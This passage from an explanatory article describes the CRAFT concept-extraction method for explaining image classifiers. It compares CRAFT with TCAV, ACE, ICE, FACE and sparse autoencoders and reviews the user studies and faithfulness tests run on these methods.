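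With this derivative, CRAFT can use any gradient-based attribution method. For instance, the "chain saw" maps use Grad-CAM. Black-box methods also work and do not need the derivative. Sobol or HSIC attribution could hide patches of the picture and record the amount of "ski pants" instead of the "shovel" score.

### How the design differs from TCAV, ACE and ICE

With TCAV, the user supplies example pictures of a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with as few as 30. A simple classifier learns to separate the activations of these pictures from those of random ones, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of the category's pictures for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the category score. To filter out meaningless concepts,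 Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times and check that the scores are consistent.

A TCAV user knows what the concept is supposed to mean and can test a specific worry, such as whether gender affects a prediction. CRAFT does not guarantee that a particular concept will appear in its bank, but it can find concepts that few people would think to test for, such as ski pants in a shovel classifier.

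The two importance scores also differ in that TCAV measures only the direction of a concept's effect, and Sobol indices measure only its size. In the small example, both concepts raise the score, so each would have a TCAV score of 1. If the second concept lowered the score instead, its TCAV score would be 0, but the Sobol shares would remain 0.8 and 0.2. Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices mainly because gradients in neural networks are noisy, especially far from the output.

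In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) used ACE to find concepts. They took 50 pictures per category and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. They padded the segments with grey, computed their activations and used these to sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre. They kept the 40 segments closest to each centre, dropped clusters that were too small or came from too few pictures, and ranked the rest by TCAV score. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures inspected, so the finding is much like the one about ski pants.

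CRAFT's crops don't need grey padding, which could affect the activations. NMF also allows an activation to contain several concepts. If (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) were cluster centres, k-means would assign the activation (2, 3, 2) only to the second, because it is closer (a distance of 2.2 against 3.2). The explanation would leave out the concept that contributes 6 of the 9 points. But ACE's segments have the advantage of following visible outlines, whereas a square crop can easily include both a trouser leg and the snow behind it.

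Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe these approaches as forms of dictionary learning, which expresses data as combinations of learned elements. K-means and NMF both approximate $A$ by $UW^{\mathsf T}$, but k-means allows only one concept per row of $U$. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) takes the same view and describes all the non-negative combinations of a set of concepts geometrically, as a cone.

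CRAFT's closest predecessor is ICE, which also uses NMF and was described by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE factorizes the activations at every position of the network's last feature map, and the amount of each concept at each position forms a coarse heatmap. Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, which puts the activations from all positions into one table, so similar grass should get the same concept wherever it appears.

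| | TCAV | ACE | ICE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | User's example pictures | Clusters of image segments | NMF on each position | NMF on crops |
| Layer | User's choice | User's choice | Usually the last feature map | User's choice, then earlier layers |
| Importance | Share of pictures with a positive gradient | TCAV score | Average gradient | Total Sobol index |

### The limits that the authors concede

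The same activations can have more than one non-negative factorization, as *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) discusses in detail. Suppose there are only two crops, with activations (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3). The concepts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) rebuild both exactly, in amounts of 1 and 1 for the first crop and 2 and 1 for the second. But the two activations themselves could equally well serve as the concepts. Adding one crop that contains only (2, 0, 1) and another that contains only (0, 3, 1) would rule out every alternative, apart from changes of scale and order. Small crops may therefore help, since they are more likely to isolate a single feature.

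CRAFT's factorization may not be unique, which matters because people read the concepts as facts about the network. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), the interpretability of NMF is closely tied to the uniqueness of its solution. Finding the best factorization exactly is also too hard at scale, so CRAFT improves $U$ and $W$ in turn until it reaches a solution that may be only locally best. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs but acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee.

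CRAFT also needs enough pictures of a category. In their code package, Fel and colleagues advise using at least 500, although one example in the Xplique documentation uses 50. Recursion requires more pictures, because two rounds of splitting leave only 1% of the original crops. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are in layers that end in ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

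Finally, some concepts are hard to name even from the image crops that represent them best, and a person may choose the name they expected to find. Fel and colleagues suggest that synthetic images or automatic captions could help. They know of no mathematical measure of how understandable a concept is, so comparing methods on this point requires slow and expensive experiments with people.

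## Are CRAFT's concepts faithful to the model and useful to people?

CRAFT clearly helped people predict a model's decisions in one of the three tasks its developers tried. In another, it did about as well as the best heatmaps, and in the third, people who saw its explanations did worse than people who saw none. The evidence on faithfulness is also mixed. CRAFT ranks its concepts better than TCAV does, but the concepts can leave out information the model needs for its prediction.

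### A test of usefulness with 1,150 people

The three tasks come from an earlier DEEL study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Colin, Fel and colleagues reasoned that people who understand a model should be able to predict its output on new images. They recruited 1,150 participants through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In the husky task, a network tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. In the leaf task, a network distinguishes two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to learn to use details such as the veins and edges. In the fox task, ResNet50 tells kit foxes from red foxes and gets half of the selected photographs wrong. The network in the husky task was also wrong on half of the pictures, so knowing the animals did little to help participants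 predict the model's answers.

Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images, and repeated this process for a total of three rounds. One group saw no explanations, and six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method while they studied. An eighth group saw decoy heatmaps that did not depend on the model and marked visually striking regions. Nobody saw explanations during the tests, because a heatmap could give away the answer.

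Utility is a group's average accuracy divided by that of the group with no explanations. In the husky task, for example, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people without explanations, so Grad-CAM's Utility was 1.34.

In the husky task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than no explanation. In the leaf task, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Saliency did. Saliency, which colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, had tied for the worst heatmap method in the husky task. None of the six methods helped in the fox task.

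The heatmaps' Deletion scores did not predict their Utility, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. This is a problem for the comparisons of Sobol and HSIC attribution, which rely heavily on Deletion. Colin and colleagues tested neither method, so their study gives no direct evidence of how useful Sobol and HSIC heatmaps are.

Colin and colleagues did find a possible reason for the failure on foxes. The heatmaps highlighted regions that looked very similar in the two species, according to a computer measure that approximates human judgments. They suggested that people needed to know what the model was responding to as well as where, and CRAFT is meant to add the "what".

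### CRAFT's results on the same tasks

Fel and colleagues ran the tasks with CRAFT, ACE, and a version of CRAFT that showed the concepts but no heatmaps. Their figures for the heatmap methods and the no-explanation group match the earlier study's exactly, so they apparently recruited new participants only for the three concept conditions. Each of these had 22 to 32 people per task.

| Utility | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
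|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | 1.13 (Saliency, SmoothGrad) | 1.00 (Saliency) |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT's success in the husky task is unlikely to be due to chance. Its users were right 94.5% of the time, 12 percentage points more than Grad-CAM users. Users who saw only the concepts did just slightly better than Grad-CAM users, so most of the gain came from seeing the concepts and their locations together. The task also suits CRAFT, since image crops showing snow make a background bias easy to spot.

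The leaf result is closer to a tie. CRAFT users were right 86.1% of the time and SmoothGrad users 85.0%. With 32 people answering 21 test questions each, the standard error on CRAFT's figure is at least 1.3 points, which is more than the 1.1-point difference. In the CRAFT paper's abstract, Fel and colleagues describe a significant improvement in two of the three tasks, but they report no significance test for Utility.

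In the fox task, people using CRAFT were right 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance. People without explanations were right 59.9% of the time, and every heatmap method also scored higher than CRAFT. In principle, CRAFT showed people what the model was responding to, which heatmaps did not. Its low score suggests that the lack of this information was not the only reason heatmaps failed on foxes.

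One possible reason is that CRAFT builds a separate set of concepts for each category. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *FaCT* that such sets give a limited view of the features that categories share. They built a network with one set of concepts for all categories and used it to study a basketball photograph that the network had labelled "volleyball". Concepts such as the ball and the jerseys contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, which helps explain the confusion. A shared set might make the fox mistakes easier to understand too, but their user study did not test this. In that study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were, and CRAFT was not among the methods compared.

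### Are sub-concepts easier to understand?

CRAFT's recursive step splits an unclear concept into smaller ones. Fel and colleagues tested this step in separate experiments with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, all unpaid volunteers.

In the intruder experiment, participants saw five crops from the same category, one of which came from a different concept, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts found 70.2% of the intruders among ordinary concepts and 74.8% among sub-concepts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Laypeople found 61.1% and 67.0%, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.043). The scores are well above chance, so the concepts look coherent to people, but the evidence that splitting them into sub-concepts helps is weak.

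The other experiment gave a clearer result. Participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group of images it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and laypeople 75.0% (p < 0.001 for both). However, a crop will usually seem to fit better in a smaller group of similar crops, whatever method produced the group. The result supports the claim that crops in a sub-concept look more alike than those in the larger concept, but does not establish that the network uses the sub-concepts.

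### Does CRAFT rank its concepts correctly?

Fel and colleagues tested the importance scores by running Deletion and Insertion on concepts instead of pixels, using 100,000 ImageNet images and five repetitions. The category score fell faster in Deletion and rose faster in Insertion when concepts were ranked by Sobol indices rather than TCAV scores. This also held when they extracted the concepts with three other factorization methods instead of NMF.

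TCAV is a fairly weak baseline here because it ignores the size of a concept's effect. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared Sobol indices with a stronger baseline, the concepts' contributions in a network where these contributions sum exactly to each category score. Removing concepts in order of contribution reduced the score and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of Sobol index, especially at earlier layers.

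Part of this gap may arise because Sobol indices ignore the sign of a contribution, so they can rank a concept highly even when removing it raises the score. The comparison also favours the built-in contributions, which are exact only because of how the team designed the network. Exact contributions are not available at the earlier layers of an ordinary ResNet50.

### Do the concepts preserve the prediction?

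Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, question the concepts themselves, which a ranking test takes as given. CRAFT chooses concepts that reconstruct the activations as closely as possible, but a small error in the activations can change the prediction a lot.

Suppose an activation is (2, 3, 2) and the score is 3 times the first channel plus the second, which makes 9. If the concepts rebuild the activation as (1.8, 3, 2), the squared error is 0.04 and the score drops to 8.4. If they rebuild it as (2, 3, 1.8), the squared error is the same but the score is still 9. NMF penalizes both errors equally, although only the first affects the model's output.

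FACE therefore adds a penalty to the factorization:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UW^{\mathsf T})\big)$$

As before, $A$ holds the activations, $UW^{\mathsf T}$ holds the activations rebuilt from concepts, and $h$ is the rest of the network. The KL divergence measures how much the category probabilities change when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

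Bhusal and colleagues took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from CRAFT's or FACE's concepts, and passed these through the rest of the network. The network still classified all the images correctly in every category tested with FACE's concepts, but only 40% of the "Train" images with CRAFT's. CRAFT's explanation of "Train" would therefore describe activations that usually lead to a different answer.

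"Train" seems to be a bad case rather than a typical one. The averages for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet categories are much closer:

| | Error in rebuilt activations (lower is better) | Shift in predictions (lower is better) | Concept deletion (higher is better) | Concept insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
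| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

Concept deletion is the area above the accuracy curve as the most important concepts are removed, so higher scores are better, unlike in the pixel version of Deletion. ICE had the smallest error in the activations but the largest shift in the predictions, which fits the argument behind FACE. However, ICE factorizes single positions rather than crops, so its error may not be strictly comparable. CRAFT's shift was only slightly larger than FACE's on this network, but on MobileNetV2 it was 0.400, compared with 0.221 for FACE.

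FACE has an advantage in these tests because it is optimised to keep predictions intact. It also needs tuning. Bhusal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00001 for ImageNet and to 100,000 for a collection of celebrity faces. On the faces, its lead in concept deletion was small, at 0.635 against 0.604.

The two methods can also give different explanations of the same network. For the category "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on the face. They did no study with people, so it is unknown whether FACE's concepts are as easy to understand as CRAFT's. Someone who prefers CRAFT can still check whether the rebuilt activations give the same prediction, which takes one run of $h$ per image. If those for the astronaut photograph no longer produced the prediction "shovel", the concepts "dirt" and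 "ski pants" would be an incomplete explanation at best.

### CRAFT on 90 versions of three networks

Most tests of CRAFT use fully trained networks. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, also applied it to partly trained ones. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny on ten sets of 80 ImageNet categories each. For the analysis, they chose three of these sets and ten stages of each network's training, which gave 90 versions with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

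For ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, removing the most important concepts did more damage as the networks became more accurate. This was also true when the team retrained the networks without those concepts, which is a stricter test because the networks can adapt. For VGG16, an older and simpler design, the scores stayed low throughout. A third faithfulness measure, the correlation between importance and effect, showed no consistent trend for any network.

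The team also scrambled the networks' weights to see how much the explanations changed. A faithful explanation should change a lot, because scrambling destroys what the network has learned. Fel and colleagues had run a simple version of this check on ResNet50 and reported that CRAFT passed. After scrambling, CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" mostly reflected colours, but Fel and colleagues showed the result for only that category and judged it by eye.

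Less reassuringly, Göller and colleagues found that CRAFT's explanations changed less under scrambling as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate. VGG16 showed no clear trend. They write in their introduction that this sensitivity improves with training in the two newer networks, but their detailed results show it getting worse for CRAFT.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this finding, because the team had to adapt the measures to CRAFT and, in at least some of the tests, combined its concept heatmaps into one map. They note that combining them smooths the explanations heavily, and smooth maps may look alike even when the underlying concepts differ. Still, the finding is a reason to repeat the scrambling check on the network under study rather than rely on the one "chain saw" example.

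### From CRAFT to sparse autoencoders

CRAFT uses 25 concepts per category, while more recent work on large vision models often uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with thousands of concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues treat both approaches, along with ACE and ICE, as forms of dictionary learning. All of these methods approximate activations by combinations of concepts, but they place different restrictions on the concepts and on how much of each one is used.

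In an SAE, a small neural network computes the amounts directly from the activation, and most of them must be zero. Principal component analysis (PCA), another method in the family, requires the concepts to be at right angles to each other. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA with k-means and NMF on ResNet50, using ten ImageNet categories with 16,000 images each:

| | Relative error in rebuilt activations | Share of amounts that are zero | Change in concepts between subsets of the data |
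|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

NMF comes close to PCA's accuracy while producing much more consistent concepts, and its many zeros make each explanation shorter. These are good reasons for CRAFT to use NMF on a network like ResNet50. But plain NMF can't be applied directly to many larger models, because their activations can be negative. Unlike SAE training, the usual NMF algorithms also don't process the data in small batches.

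The comparison with SAEs on larger models is not a DEEL result. It came later, when Fel had moved to Harvard and was working with researchers there and at institutions including York University and Google DeepMind. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on models including DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from images without category labels. They replaced plain NMF with Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, two variants that accept negative activations.

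At equal sparsity (the same share of zeros), the SAEs rebuilt the activations better. On DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, a TopK SAE, which keeps only the few largest concept amounts, accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the activations, compared with 67.4% for Semi-NMF.

The SAEs were much less stable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues retrained each method on the same data with a different random seed, paired the most similar concepts from the two runs, and averaged their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Semi-NMF scored 0.93 and the TopK SAE only 0.54. They interpret this as roughly half of the concepts surviving a new run, although the average could also mean that most concepts shifted moderately. Either way, an engineer who found a "ski pants" concept in one run might not find it in the next.

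Their remedy is to tie each concept to real data. In an archetypal SAE, a concept $w_j$ must be close to a weighted average of actual activations:

$$w_j = \sum_i b_{ji}\,c_i + \lambda_j, \qquad b_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i b_{ji} = 1$$

The $c_i$ are 32,000 representative points that k-means finds among the activations. The correction $\lambda_j$ lets the concept move a short distance from the average, and a strict version of the method omits it. An ordinary SAE can place its concepts anywhere, so many different sets of concepts may rebuild the data about equally well, and the restriction rules out most of these sets. With the correction, the archetypal SAE accounted for 89.3% of the variation, nearly as much as the TopK SAE, and had a stability of 0.93, close to that of Semi-NMF.

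The restriction may prevent the method from finding some concepts. Suppose the only activations are (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3), which mix the concepts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) in different amounts. Every weighted average of the two activations has at least 2 in the first channel and exactly 3 in the second, so the strict version cannot find either concept. It needs some images in which a concept appears almost alone, which is also when NMF is most likely to have a unique solution.

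Fel, Lubana and colleagues used artificial images, each a collage of four objects such as gems, to check whether the method finds the right concepts. They measured how accurately a single concept could show whether each object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE with the correction scored 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the TopK SAE and 0.83 for Semi-NMF. Convex-NMF was just as stable as the archetypal SAE but scored only 0.76, so stability alone does not explain the improvement.
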